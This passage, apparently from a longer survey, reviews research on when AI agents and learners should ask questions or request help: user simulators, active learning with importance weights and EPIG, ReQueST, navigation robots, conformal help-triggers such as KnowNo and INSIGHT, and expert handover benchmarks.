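Training with the simplest role-play raised the assistant's score with the role-play simulator from 68.5 to 88.5, but people noticed no overall improvement. This assistant won 50.6 percent of comparisons with the untrained one, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1 percent against the untrained one and 57.3 percent against the one trained with role-play.

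This is good evidence that a more realistic simulator can train an assistant that people prefer, although each assistant was trained only once. The participants' comparisons didn't include the assistant trained with personas, so the evidence for an advantage over better role-play comes only from automated tests. The participants also judged whole replies to writing requests, so their preferences are weak evidence of whether an assistant asks the right questions.

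A simulator can be useful for training without scoring well on Zhou and colleagues' index. UserLM-8B, built in much the same way as Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator, scored 62.0, while GPT-4o playing a role scored 71.2. The tasks may explain the difference. A customer in τ-bench has to follow a detailed script, which a model trained to imitate casual users may do badly. A user who wants help with a blog post has no script.

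*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* tested its two customer-service agents with 36 people in 239 chats. To keep participants from giving all the information at once, the software revealed the facts of each case gradually and suggested what they might say next. The agent trained with generated personas completed 36.4 percent of tasks, compared with 29.5 percent for the other agent. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, which the paper describes in relative terms as a 23 percent improvement. If each agent had about half of the chats, a difference this large could easily arise by chance. When the researchers compared the agents within each task, the odds of success were about twice as high for the agent trained with personas, but they report no margin of error for that estimate.

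The difference in unwanted actions was larger relative to its likely error. Unwanted actions occurred in 10.2 percent of chats with the agent trained with personas and 18.6 percent of chats with the other agent. The agent trained with personas also made fewer tool calls, 5.0 per chat compared with 7.9, but its chats were longer, averaging 15.2 turns compared with 13.5.

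## Do questions a learner chose for itself prepare it for a test it did not choose?

A learner may also ask questions to build its own training data, rather than to get help with the current task. Researchers call this active learning. The learner has many examples without answers, chooses which ones to have answered, and trains on the replies. Its choices make the training data differ from the test data even if nothing in the world has changed.

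In the main experiment on this problem, a learner that chose its own questions did at least as well on a standard test as one trained on the standard questions, and it needed fewer questions. The result depended heavily on how the learner chose. Asking about whatever it was least sure of, a common rule, worked worse than choosing at random.

Like the expert's labels in DAgger, the replies only correct the learner, so it doesn't come to depend on them. But it may practise on the wrong mix of questions.

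### Questions about simple pictures

In *Learning by Asking Questions*, Misra, Girshick and colleagues (2017) used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with questions about things like an object's color or the number of objects. The standard training set has 70,000 pictures and 700,000 questions with answers. The researchers gave their learner all the pictures but only 70,000 of the questions. It had to write any further questions itself, and a program with a full description of each scene answered them.

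For each picture, one network proposed questions of randomly chosen types. Another network removed questions that made no sense, such as one about the size of a purple cube that wasn't in the picture, until 50 good candidates remained. A third, the answering network, tried to answer all 50, and a selection rule then picked one to ask.

The rule favored questions on which the answering network was improving fastest. For every possible answer *a*, such as "red" or "three", the learner kept track of its accuracy *s*(*a*). It gave each question the score

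*h* = Σ *v*(*a*) × [*s*(*a*) now − *s*(*a*) 20 rounds ago] / *s*(*a*) now,

where *v*(*a*) is the probability that the answering network gives to *a*, and the sum covers all answers. Suppose accuracy on "red" has risen from 50 to 60 percent while accuracy on "three" is stuck at 30 percent. Then "red" contributes 0.1/0.6, or 0.17, times its probability, and "three" contributes nothing. The learner usually asked the question with the highest score, but one time in ten it explored by choosing at random. It began mostly with colors, moved on to sizes and shapes, and finally took up counting.

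The researchers then trained a new answering network from scratch on the 70,000 starting questions plus those the learner had asked. The table compares its results with those of a network of the same design that was trained on standard questions and given the same test.

| Answers beyond the first 70,000 | Self-chosen questions | Standard questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.4% | 49.4% |
| 70,000 | 61.1% | 55.1% |
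| 140,000 | 67.6% | 57.5% |
| 210,000 | 72.8% | 65.6% |
| 350,000 | 78.0% | 72.4% |
| 560,000 | 78.2% | 74.8% |
| 630,000 | 79.1% | 77.2% |

The self-chosen set did slightly better than the full standard set with 40 percent fewer questions (420,000 in all, compared with 700,000). The lead peaked at 10.1 points after 140,000 further answers. The final lead of 1.9 points is less certain because another run of the same method ended at 78.2 percent.

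The test favored the standard questions, because it had the same mix of question types and answers as the standard training set. So a learner can change the mix considerably and still do well. But this learner had good information about the test, since its starting questions came from the standard set and it drew its question types from CLEVR's own list of 90. When it started with 20,000 questions instead of 70,000, it finished at 76.2 percent, a point below the result with the standard set. The experiment doesn't show how well a learner would do if it had to guess what kinds of question the test would contain.

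Poor questions could also lower accuracy. Without the network that removed senseless questions, accuracy fell from 49.4 to 46.3 percent after the first 70,000 answers and reached only 63.4 percent after 630,000. With a perfect filter, final accuracy was 81.1 percent.

### Other people's questions and other models

Misra and colleagues also tested their networks on CLEVR-Humans, a set of questions that people wrote about the same kind of pictures, with a different mix of answers from the standard set. The researchers describe the self-chosen questions as 50 percent more efficient than the standard ones on this test, so the benefit didn't depend on the test resembling CLEVR's own questions.

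Accuracy still fell when the questions changed. A network of the same design that trained on standard questions got 50.2 percent right on CLEVR-Humans, about 27 points less than on the standard test. Choosing questions well reduced the number of answers the learner needed, but the researchers call for models that are less sensitive to changes in the questions.

Data that one model chose might suit only that model. To check this, the researchers had a stronger network, FiLM, choose the questions and then trained three designs on the results. With 630,000 answers, a new copy of FiLM got 97.3 percent right on the standard test. The design in the table above got 82.3 percent, slightly more than with its own questions, although with 210,000 answers it had done worse with FiLM's questions than with its own. The simplest design improved only from 47.1 to 52.7 percent, and it may be too limited for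 these questions whichever model chooses them.

### Why the learner misjudges its average error

Suppose the restaurant assistant has 1,000 practice requests, of which 900 are ordinary and 100 are hard. It gets 5 percent of the ordinary ones wrong and 40 percent of the hard ones, so its average error is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%.

The assistant picks 100 bookings for a human to grade, 50 of each kind. On average, the assistant will get 22.5 percent of them wrong, nearly three times its true error rate. This selection also affects training, which reduces the average error on the graded requests, because hard requests now make up half of them instead of a tenth.

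The usual correction is to weight each result by how common its kind is in the whole pool compared with the graded sample. An ordinary request gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and a hard one gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted error is

0.5 × 1.8 × 5% + 0.5 × 0.2 × 40% = 8.5%,

which is correct.

These are called importance weights, and they can make the estimate vary widely. If the assistant picks 95 hard requests and 5 ordinary ones, each ordinary request gets a weight of 18, so a mistake on one of them adds 18 percentage points to the estimate. About three times in four, the assistant makes no mistakes on the ordinary requests and the estimate comes out near 4 percent. Most of the rest of the time, it makes one and the estimate is about 22 percent. The estimate would be right on average over many repetitions, but the assistant gets only one.

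The weights need a further adjustment when a learner picks examples one at a time and never picks the same one twice, because the pool shrinks as it goes. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive the weight for the *m*th of *M* examples from a pool of *N*:

*v* = 1 + [(*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*)] × [1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1].

Here *q* is the learner's probability of picking that example at that step. If it chose uniformly at random from the *N* − *m* + 1 examples left, *q* is 1/(*N* − *m* + 1) and the weight is 1. An example it was unlikely to pick gets more weight. The correction works fully only if every remaining example has some chance of selection, so a learner that always takes its top choice must add some randomness.

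Weighting doesn't always make the estimate more erratic. If the learner favors examples where its error is large, those examples get small weights, and the products of error and weight become more even. In theory, a learner that picked each example with probability proportional to its error on that example could measure its average error exactly from any number of answers, but it would have to know all the errors beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues found high variance in a simple regression problem where the selection rule was poor. With a better selection rule and a network that classified handwritten digits, the weighted estimate varied no more than the unweighted one, and sometimes less.

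### When the bias helps

Correcting the estimate of the error produced a better model when Farquhar and colleagues fitted a straight line to curved data. A straight line can't fit every point, so having too many unusual points pulls the whole line towards them, and weights undo this pull.

For neural networks, the weights made no difference or made the results slightly worse, even where they gave a more accurate and less variable estimate of the error. The researchers attribute this to a second bias. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, which makes its training error too low an estimate, while choosing hard examples pushes the estimate too high. On the digits, the two biases were of similar size and partly cancelled out, so removing one left the other with nothing to offset it. On pictures of clothes, the bias from overfitting was much larger, so correcting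 for the choice of examples couldn't help much.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend the weights for measuring the error of a finished model, where overfitting no longer interferes, but not for training every kind of model. The weights also only make the chosen examples representative of the pool they came from. If the restaurant assistant's practice requests come from one city and its customers live in another, even a perfect correction gives its error rate for the first city.

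### Questions about things the test never contains

A popular way to choose examples is Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. It uses a model that keeps many possible settings of its parameters, θ, and considers some more probable than others. If *H* stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, the score of an unlabelled example *x* with unknown label *y* is

BALD(*x*) = *H*[*y* given *x*] − average over θ of *H*[*y* given *x* and θ].

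The score is high when the model's overall prediction of the label is uncertain but each parameter setting gives a confident prediction. The settings' predictions must then differ, so the label will help show which settings are right.

Nothing in this formula refers to the test. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) shows how badly this can go wrong for a model that learns an unknown curve and has to predict its height between 0 and 1. The learner asks for the height at *M* positions: *M*, 2*M*, 3*M* and so on up to *M*². When *M* is large, these points are so far apart that the height at one reveals almost nothing about the height at another. Each answer therefore provides about half a bit of new information about the curve, and the total grows without limit as *M* increases. But the points also move farther from the stretch between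 0 and 1, so the information about the test shrinks towards zero.

The proposed alternative, expected predictive information gain (EPIG), measures how much a label would reduce uncertainty about the test:

EPIG(*x*) = average of { *H*[*y*\* given *x*\*] − *H*[*y*\* given *x*\*, *x* and *y*] }.

Here *x*\* is a test input, *y*\* is its unknown label, and the average covers test inputs and the labels *y* that the model considers possible for *x*. The restaurant assistant might learn a lot from an answer about a banquet for 300 on a boat. But if its customers only book dinners for two, that answer hardly changes its predictions for them, so it gets a low score.

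To use EPIG, developers need a sample of test inputs but not their labels. For example, if privacy rules forbid developers to show real customers' requests to a grader, they could still use those requests to choose the assistant's questions. In classification tasks, EPIG takes more computation than BALD because the program has to consider each candidate together with many test inputs.

Bickford Smith and colleagues tested both rules on handwritten digits. In one task, the model had to tell 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits, and the answer for the other eight was "neither". With up to 300 labels, EPIG did much better than BALD on this task. Its advantage was smaller when the test contained all ten digits in equal numbers. In an artificial task with a pool of 100,000 points, BALD did much worse than random choice, even though the pool and the test data came from the same source,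 because BALD tends to select unusual points and a larger pool contains more of them.

EPIG also did well on the digits when the researchers used the pool as a stand-in for the test, even in the task with 1s and 7s. This may be because predicting labels across the pool already required the model to separate 1s and 7s from everything else. These were small classification problems, so they don't show whether EPIG would help a language model choose its training questions.

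The idea predates its name, and *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces it to David MacKay's 1992 work. *Causal-EPIG* (2025) adapts it to estimating how much a treatment would help different people when those available for study differ from those who will receive the treatment.

### When the model is confidently wrong

Knowing the test inputs may not be enough if the model's uncertainty estimates are wrong. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that sorts pictures of birds into water birds and land birds. Most water birds in the pool appear in front of water, so the program learns to judge by the background. It then confidently labels a duck on a lawn as a land bird. A rule that selects uncertain pictures for labeling will tend to skip the duck, though its label would correct the mistake. If the test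 has many more ducks on lawns than the pool, the program will do badly.

Their remedy uses information about where each picture came from, such as the camera or the region. The learner averages its uncertainty over all the unlabelled pictures from each source and asks about pictures from the sources with the highest averages. This reduces the effect of a few pictures about which it is wrongly confident. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues report better accuracy on the group of pictures where the learner does worst. The method still requires the learner to be more uncertain, on average, about the unusual pictures. If it were confidently wrong about nearly everything from one region, its average uncertainty for that region would be low.

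Other work suggests that some losses have little to do with how the learner chooses. *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026) examines programs that mark defects in images. Performance hardly suffered when the test images contained more defects than the pool the learner chose from, but it fell sharply when they contained fewer. It fell under every selection rule, and the ranking of the rules did not change.

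Developers who can list several possible tests could instead train for all of them. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) presents an algorithm for this and proves that, when the target error ε isn't too strict, the number of labels it needs grows no faster than

(*d* + *k*) × θ × ln(1/ε).

In this formula, *d* measures how flexible the classifier is and *k* is the number of possible tests. The factor θ reflects how often classifiers that fit the answers so far still disagree, on the test where they disagree most. Because the formula adds *d* and *k* instead of multiplying them, preparing for one more test can take far fewer questions than starting again. But the learner must be able to draw examples from every possible test.

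### Asking about situations that haven't happened

A learner restricted to its training environment can't ask about states that never occur there. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method that lets the learner make up such states. It is for tasks where the user knows what counts as good behaviour but can't write it down as a reward. The learner asks the user to judge examples, trains a reward model on the judgments, and uses that model to guide an agent.

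ReQueST first learns to predict how the world responds to actions, and uses these predictions to compose imaginary sequences of behaviour. The user labels each step good, unsafe or neutral. The learner looks for the sequence τ with the highest value of

*J*(τ) + λ log *p*(τ),

where *p*(τ) is the probability of the sequence according to its predictions and λ determines how realistic the sequence must be. *J* takes four forms, each of which produces its own question. One favors sequences on which several copies of the reward model disagree, and another favors sequences unlike any the user has judged. A third picks what the reward model considers excellent, so that the user can catch behaviour that only looks good to the model. The last picks what it considers terrible, which supplies examples of danger.

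In one experiment, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal without entering a trap. During training it started near the lower left corner, far from the trap, but in the test it started in the upper right corner, with the trap in its way. Two comparison methods asked only about places the agent visited in training, so they never learned about the trap, and their agents got caught in it 75 percent of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognized every unsafe state, and its agent always avoided the trap.

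Reddy and colleagues designed this test as a check in which unrealistic questions were bound to help. ReQueST could ask about any point in the square, while the comparison methods could not. When the researchers let a simpler method ask about random points anywhere in the square, it also learned, but more slowly. Being able to ask about the trap at all therefore mattered more than choosing the best question. In a similar test with handwritten digits, the learner trained on 5 to 9 and was tested on 0 to 4, but the part of ReQueST that generated images had already seen all ten digits.

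A car-racing game gives better evidence that the choice of questions matters. Even though training and test conditions were the same, ReQueST beat random choice among imaginary sequences. It also beat the methods that asked only about real driving, which rarely left the road and so provided few examples of danger. The most realistic questions worked best in this game, whereas crossing the square required unrealistic ones. A developer who doesn't know how the test will differ can't be sure which kind of question to use.

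In tests of the digit and navigation models under their training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods and sometimes did worse, since some of its questions had been about unfamiliar states that these tests didn't contain. All the users in these experiments were programs that gave correct labels. A real person might struggle to judge an imaginary scene, especially an unrealistic one.

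## Do agents know when to ask in unfamiliar tasks and environments?

A robot needs more help in a building it has never seen than in one it knows. Asking someone who can answer its questions can make up for part of what it lacks, but whatever prompts it to ask, such as a measure of its uncertainty, may stop working in unfamiliar conditions. In navigation experiments, help raised success by more points in new buildings than in familiar ones. On a robot arm, however, a learned trigger for requesting help caught 78 percent of the steps that needed it in familiar scenes and only 43 percent in altered ones.

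### Finding a towel in a strange house

In *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention*, Nguyen, Dey and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated robot to find objects in 3D scans of real buildings. Each request named an object and a room, such as a towel in the kitchen. The robot saw only the view in front of it and had to stop within two metres of the object. When it asked for help, a program with a full map described the next four correct actions, such as turning 60 degrees right and going forward. The robot could ask only enough questions to get directions for about 40 percent of its steps.

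The budget, the answerer and each robot's way of asking were the same in training and testing, but half of the tests took place in new buildings. The table gives success rates in percent.

| When the robot asked | Familiar buildings | New buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| From the start until its budget ran out | 40.3 | 20.0 |
| At random steps | 43.0 | 25.1 |
| When its learned asking policy chose to | 52.1 | 34.5 |
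| When a teacher program with the map chose to | 52.3 | 35.0 |

Receiving answers raised the robot's success rate by 23.7 points in familiar buildings and 28.1 points in new ones. The success rate of the robot that never asked fell by more than three quarters in new buildings, while that of the robot with a learned asking policy fell by only about a third. Learned timing beat random timing by about nine points in both familiar and new buildings.

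Nguyen and colleagues also examined in detail one test run that had success rates of 52.0 and 34.5 percent. The robot made more than half of its requests in the first fifth of its steps, and it made early requests more often in new buildings.

### Learning to ask from a robot that rarely gets lost

The asking policy learned by imitating the teacher program, which requested help under five rules. Three used information that the robot also had and applied when the robot gave nearly equal probability to every action, had stayed in one place for nine steps, or had at least as many requests left as steps. The other two required the map and applied when the robot was more than eight metres from the shortest path, or had reached the object but was about to keep walking.

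With only the first three rules, the robot succeeded in 51.9 percent of tasks in familiar buildings and 35.5 percent in new ones, about the same as with all five. With only the two map rules, its success rates were 30.7 and 5.6 percent, close to those of the robot that never asked. Reducing the eight-metre limit to four metres raised these rates to 39.5 and 8.8 percent.

The robot had no map during the test, so it had to predict from its own view when the map-based rules would tell it to ask. By late in training, it had memorized its practice routes and rarely made mistakes, so most examples taught it not to ask. It often got lost in a new building, but it had seen few examples of getting lost. Nguyen and colleagues also blame the small number of training buildings.

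The restaurant assistant would have the same problem if it learned to ask whenever it was about to book the wrong place, but practised on the same requests until it always booked the right one. The first three rules avoid this because the robot can check them directly in any building. They can still fail if the robot is lost but confident and keeps moving.

### Choosing what kind of help to request

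In *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé III (2021) let a navigating agent choose among three kinds of help: a fuller description of its surroundings, a fuller description of the goal, or a subgoal roughly halfway there. They first trained the navigator, the part of the agent that moves, then kept it fixed while they trained an asking policy, partly in houses the navigator hadn't seen. The asking policy could therefore practise where the navigator made mistakes, although the main results don't isolate the effect of training in unseen houses.

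| Help | Known house, new starting room | Known house, new kind of object | New house |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 16.4% | 3.0% |
| Full descriptions of surroundings and goal | 97.8% | 81.7% | 9.4% |
| Same number of requests, mostly at random times | 78.8% | 68.5% | 12.7% |
| Learned requests | 85.8% | 78.2% | 19.8% |
| Learned requests, with a navigator that always reaches subgoals | 94.3% | 95.1% | 92.6% |

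Full descriptions were enough in known houses but helped little in new ones, where the agent needed subgoals. The asking policy adapted by requesting about 3.5 times as many subgoals in new houses as when only the object was new.

The last row shows that in new houses, following directions was a bigger obstacle than asking for them. When the navigator could reach every subgoal, the agent succeeded in 92.6 percent of tasks there, although the agent also requested more subgoals. With the ordinary navigator, the agent often got useful directions that it couldn't follow.

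Nguyen and colleagues describe the rise from 3.0 to 19.8 percent as a sevenfold improvement. That figure probably overstates how much the answers helped, because the navigator had trained only with full descriptions and got sparse ones in the test. An agent trained with sparse descriptions might have done better than 3.0 percent without any answers.

The researchers also let the agent request subgoals of subgoals. This raised its success rate in new houses from 21.6 to 33.5 percent on a separate set of tasks. In familiar houses, where only the object was new, the agent asked too often. It made 4.5 subgoal requests per task instead of 1.0, but its success rate rose by just one percentage point.

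### Do the answers explain the improvement?

An agent that asks questions may do better in a new environment for reasons other than the answers. *Ask Before You Act* (Murphy, Mosesov and colleagues, 2022) tested this by replacing correct answers with random ones. Agents were trained to reach a goal in a simulated building with two rooms, then tested in one with four larger rooms. Before each move, the agent had to ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the green goal was to the north, to a program that could see everything. Because the agent had to ask every time, the experiment tests how well it used questions but not whether it knew when to ask.

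| Agent | Average reward with two rooms | Average reward with four rooms | Four rooms, random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.737 | 0.202 | n/a |
| Questions, main design | 0.803 | 0.711 | 0.565 |
| Questions, second design | 0.770 | 0.504 | 0.258 |

The main design's advantage over the agent without questions fell from 0.509 to 0.363 when the answers were random, so most of it didn't depend on correct answers. The second design's advantage also fell, from 0.302 to only 0.056. Results varied widely between the seven runs, so these figures are imprecise.

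The agents also kept learning during the test, so they had a chance to adapt to four rooms and perhaps to ignore useless answers. The main agent asked mostly about the green goal, the only object in every building. Murphy and colleagues couldn't always connect the agent's moves to the answers it had just received.

### A threshold with a guarantee

The navigation robot's designers chose its uncertainty threshold by hand. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets such a threshold from examples and guarantees how often the result will be right. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied it to robots that use a language model to plan their next step, and called their method KnowNo. In their example, a person asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one.

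The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option *y* a probability *f*(*y*). To set the threshold, the researchers collect *N* example situations, label the correct option in each, and calculate the score

κ = 1 − *f*(correct option).

A high score means that the model gave the correct option a low probability. If the robot may fail in a share ε of situations, the researchers sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call this score *q*. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with

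*f*(*y*) ≥ 1 − *q*.

If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

KnowNo uses 400 examples. With ε = 0.15, the basic method takes the 341st score. Suppose that score is 0.8. The robot then keeps options with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks.

The options kept are guaranteed to include the correct one with probability at least 1 − ε. This is because, if the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 positions in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the first 341 is therefore 341/401, or just over 85 percent. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate for this to work, but inaccurate ones can leave more options and so lead to more questions.

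This basic guarantee holds on average over all the sets of examples the researchers might have collected. KnowNo adjusts the threshold so that, with 99 percent confidence, the guarantee holds for the set they did collect. If the person always chooses correctly, the robot then completes at least the promised share of tasks. For plans with several steps, Ren and colleagues treat each whole sequence as one example and score it by the lowest probability the model gives to any correct step. They report that KnowNo needed 10 to 24 percent less help than the methods they compared it with.

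The ranking argument requires the old and new situations to be exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely. A change of environment can break this condition. Suppose the robot keeps the correct option for 90 percent of ordinary requests and 40 percent of unusual ones. If one request in ten is unusual, the overall rate is 85 percent, as promised. If the robot moves to a workplace where half of the requests are unusual, the rate falls to 65 percent with the same model and threshold.

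When requests are unfamiliar, the robot will ask more if the model spreads its probability over several options, but it will act without asking if the model puts most of its probability on a wrong option.

### A learned trigger on a robot arm

*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) compared conformal thresholds with triggers learned by a small neural network. The experiments used a robot arm in a toy kitchen, controlled by π₀-FAST, a model that takes camera images and an instruction and produces motor commands as a sequence of tokens. For every token, the researchers calculated four measures of the model's uncertainty. The network processed these measures in order and estimated whether the robot needed help.

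One version of the network learned from steps that an expert had marked when they didn't advance the task, and another learned only from whether each attempt succeeded. The conformal triggers reduced the uncertainty at each step to a single number and compared it with a threshold, which the researchers set so that the trigger would miss at most 20 percent of cases that needed help. There were 160 attempts in familiar scenes and 469 in altered scenes, where objects were in new positions or hadn't appeared in training.

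The first table gives the results for individual steps, in percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two preceding measures, as in HiL-Bench. The conformal results use entropy, one of two uncertainty scores tested.

| Trigger | Needed help caught, familiar | Needed help caught, altered | Correct requests, familiar | Correct requests, altered | F1, familiar | F1, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
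| Learned from labelled steps | 78.4 | 42.7 | 80.0 | 72.8 | 78.2 | 53.2 |
| Learned from outcomes | 18.5 | 9.6 | 85.3 | 70.5 | 28.8 | 16.7 |
| Conformal, labelled steps | 81.8 | 74.8 | 32.3 | 45.1 | 45.0 | 56.2 |
| Conformal, outcomes | 76.3 | 9.7 | 32.4 | 53.2 | 44.2 | 16.3 |

The conformal trigger based on labelled steps missed 18.2 percent of the steps that needed help in familiar scenes, within its guaranteed limit of 20 percent. In altered scenes, where the guarantee no longer applied, it missed 25.2 percent. It also requested help far too often, at about 70 percent of steps in both kinds of scene, as inferred from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

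By the same calculation, the share of steps where the robot needed help rose from about 27 percent in familiar scenes to 43 percent in altered ones. But with the trigger learned from labelled steps, the robot requested help at about 27 percent of steps in familiar scenes and 25 percent in altered ones.

The conformal trigger's higher F1 in altered scenes doesn't mean it improved, because more steps needed help there, so even a random request was more likely to be correct. Asking at every step would have given an F1 of about 43 in familiar scenes and 60 in altered ones, and no trigger in the table reached 60 in altered scenes. But F1 ignores correct decisions not to ask. When those are counted too, the trigger learned from labelled steps made the right decision at 68.6 percent of steps in altered scenes, compared with 49.9 percent for the conformal trigger and about 57 percent for never asking.

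The second table counts whole attempts. A trigger catches a failure if it requests help at least once during a failed attempt.

| Trigger | Failures caught, familiar | Failures caught, altered | Correct requests, familiar | Correct requests, altered | F1, familiar | F1, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from labelled steps | 95.7 | 90.9 | 64.2 | 75.3 | 75.2 | 82.1 |
| Learned from outcomes | 73.3 | 58.6 | 84.9 | 85.4 | 75.1 | 68.6 |
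| Conformal, labelled steps | 100.0 | 100.0 | 45.0 | 63.1 | 60.3 | 77.3 |
| Conformal, outcomes | 77.4 | 66.5 | 67.7 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 67.2 |

The conformal trigger based on labelled steps caught every failure because it asked for help in every attempt, including the successful ones. In altered scenes, the learned trigger based on labelled steps missed most of the steps that needed help, but it asked at some point during 90.9 percent of failed attempts.

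These figures also cast doubt on the most dramatic result in the first table, the fall from 76.3 to 9.7 percent for the conformal trigger based on outcomes. The 76.3 percent figure implies that the trigger made requests at about 64 percent of steps in familiar scenes. That is hard to reconcile with the second table, where the same kind of trigger made no request in about half of the familiar attempts. The two results may come from different thresholds, so the fall isn't good evidence of the effect of changing scenes.

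Karli and colleagues then tested the learned triggers on simulated tasks performed by another copy of π₀-FAST with different training. A trigger trained on labelled steps from familiar kitchen scenes caught 38.6 percent of failures. Adding the altered scenes to its training raised this to 72.4 percent, compared with 90.9 percent for a trigger trained on the simulated tasks. The more varied training set was also about four times as large, so variety may not explain the whole improvement. All these tests compared the triggers' outputs with labels, so they don't show how much a person's help would have improved the robot's work.

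### When to hand over to an expert

The navigation robot had trouble learning the two map rules, partly because it rarely made mistakes late in training. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a benchmark for a stricter version of this problem. The agent, called the novice, has mastered its training tasks but never meets an expert during training. In the test, it faces new tasks and can hand control to an expert at any step, then take it back. Because the expert acts directly, the novice can't fail by misunderstanding an answer, as the navigation robot often did in new houses.

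Each step under the expert's control has a cost:

reward = task reward − α × the expert's average reward per step.

At α = 0, using the expert carries no penalty, and at α = 1, leaving everything to the expert earns about zero. The benchmark averages results over a range of α because users may value an expert's time differently. Averaged evenly over α from 0 to 1, always relying on the expert earns about half of the expert's own reward, so it beats working alone only if the novice would earn less than that.

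Danesh and colleagues choose between candidate policies without the expert or the test tasks by simulating the test. They train a weaker copy of the novice on fewer tasks and use the real novice as the expert. The weaker copy fails at some of the training tasks, so the researchers can measure which policy hands over at useful moments. The copy should do about as badly in the simulation as the novice will on the real test tasks, so the method requires an estimate of the novice's test performance. They consider this a minimal assumption, but a developer may not have such an estimate for a truly unknown environment.

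The researchers compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks, and evaluated more than 2,600 policies. The simplest methods handed over control at random with a fixed probability. Some handed over control when an input looked unfamiliar, and others learned a policy through reinforcement learning. No method did best in every environment.

Danesh and colleagues also estimated the best possible result by training a policy with the real expert on the test tasks, which a developer couldn't do in advance. The policies the methods found performed substantially worse. The researchers attribute this gap to the simplicity of those policies, not to how the researchers chose between them.

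### Moving a questioner to another job

Some questioning skills carry over to new tasks. In HiL-Bench, practice on database tasks improved questions about coding. A clarifier trained on shop conversations also helped with airline ones, and CIGAsk's model asked some sensible questions on quiz sets it hadn't trained on. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried a larger change, from searching documents to serving customers.

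Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter language model, the questioner, on questions that require several facts. At each step, it wrote a search query or stopped. In training, the researchers returned to one point in a search, tried eight different queries, and continued the search after each. The model learned to prefer queries that led to all the required facts sooner. The researchers then tested it in τ²-bench's customer-service tasks without further training.

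One simulated customer wanted to change the boots in an order to size 8 but couldn't remember the order number or her email address. An untrained copy of the model asked for these details sixteen times. The copy trained to ask questions used her name and postcode to find her account, then found the order and the right boots.

| Questioner | Shop tasks completed, first prompt | Shop tasks completed, second prompt |
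|---|---|---|
| Same model, untrained | 13% | 12% |
| Untrained model 15 times larger | 17% | 19% |
| Trained questioner | 34% | 32% |

The trained questioner also asked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer questions per shop conversation than its untrained copy. On airline tasks, its success rate was 6 to 7 points higher. The tests used only 25 shop tasks and 17 airline tasks, but with each prompt the trained questioner did better on ten shop tasks and worse on none.

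Learning what to ask was easier than learning when to stop. In a set of document searches, the untrained model stopped in only 15.3 percent of cases where it had everything it needed. Training only on which query was better raised this to 98.7 percent, but the model also stopped too soon more often. When facts were still missing, it continued in 86.0 percent of cases, down from 96.4 percent. Adding examples that favored continuing raised that figure to about 94 percent, but the model then stopped in only 42.7 percent of cases where it had everything it needed.

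Levy and colleagues could score these decisions because the document tasks list the required facts. The customer-service tasks have no such list, so the higher success rate there doesn't show whether the questioner stopped at the right time. They also didn't train a questioner on customer service for comparison, so it is unknown how much performance was lost by training on documents instead.

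## How can training prepare an agent for rules that vary?

Developers can train an agent under all the rules that it might meet later. In each training episode, they draw the interaction rules at random. Let *p*(ρ) be the probability of drawing the rules ρ, and *J*(π, ρ) the average reward that the policy π earns under them. Training then looks for the policy with the highest value of

Σ *p*(ρ) × *J*(π, ρ).

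The film bot's half-asker and the kitchen robots with part-time teachers trained under mixed rules of this kind. In a larger recent experiment, some language models trained with varying limits on their turns, while others always had the full allowance. The models trained with varying limits did better by 7.5 percentage points when the test allowed a quarter of the turns, and did no worse when it allowed all of them. However, the main experiments on this method limit turns, tokens or tool calls, not questions to a person.

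### Telling the agent which rules apply

The result of training under varied rules depends on whether the agent knows which rules apply. Suppose a question costs 0.2 in half of the training episodes and 1 in the other half. The agent from the earlier example about prices earns 0.2 on average if it acts at once. If it asks, it earns 0.6 at the lower price but −0.2 at the higher one.

| Agent | Reward at the low price | Reward at the high price | Average |
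|---|---|---|---|
| Told the price, asks only when it is low | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Not told, always asks | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Not told, never asks | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The agent that observes the penalty for asking can do as well under each penalty as an agent trained only for that penalty. The agent that doesn't observe it has to use one policy for both. If the low penalty applies in 80 percent of training episodes, this agent's best policy is to always ask, which earns 0.44 on average but does badly in a test that uses only the high penalty.

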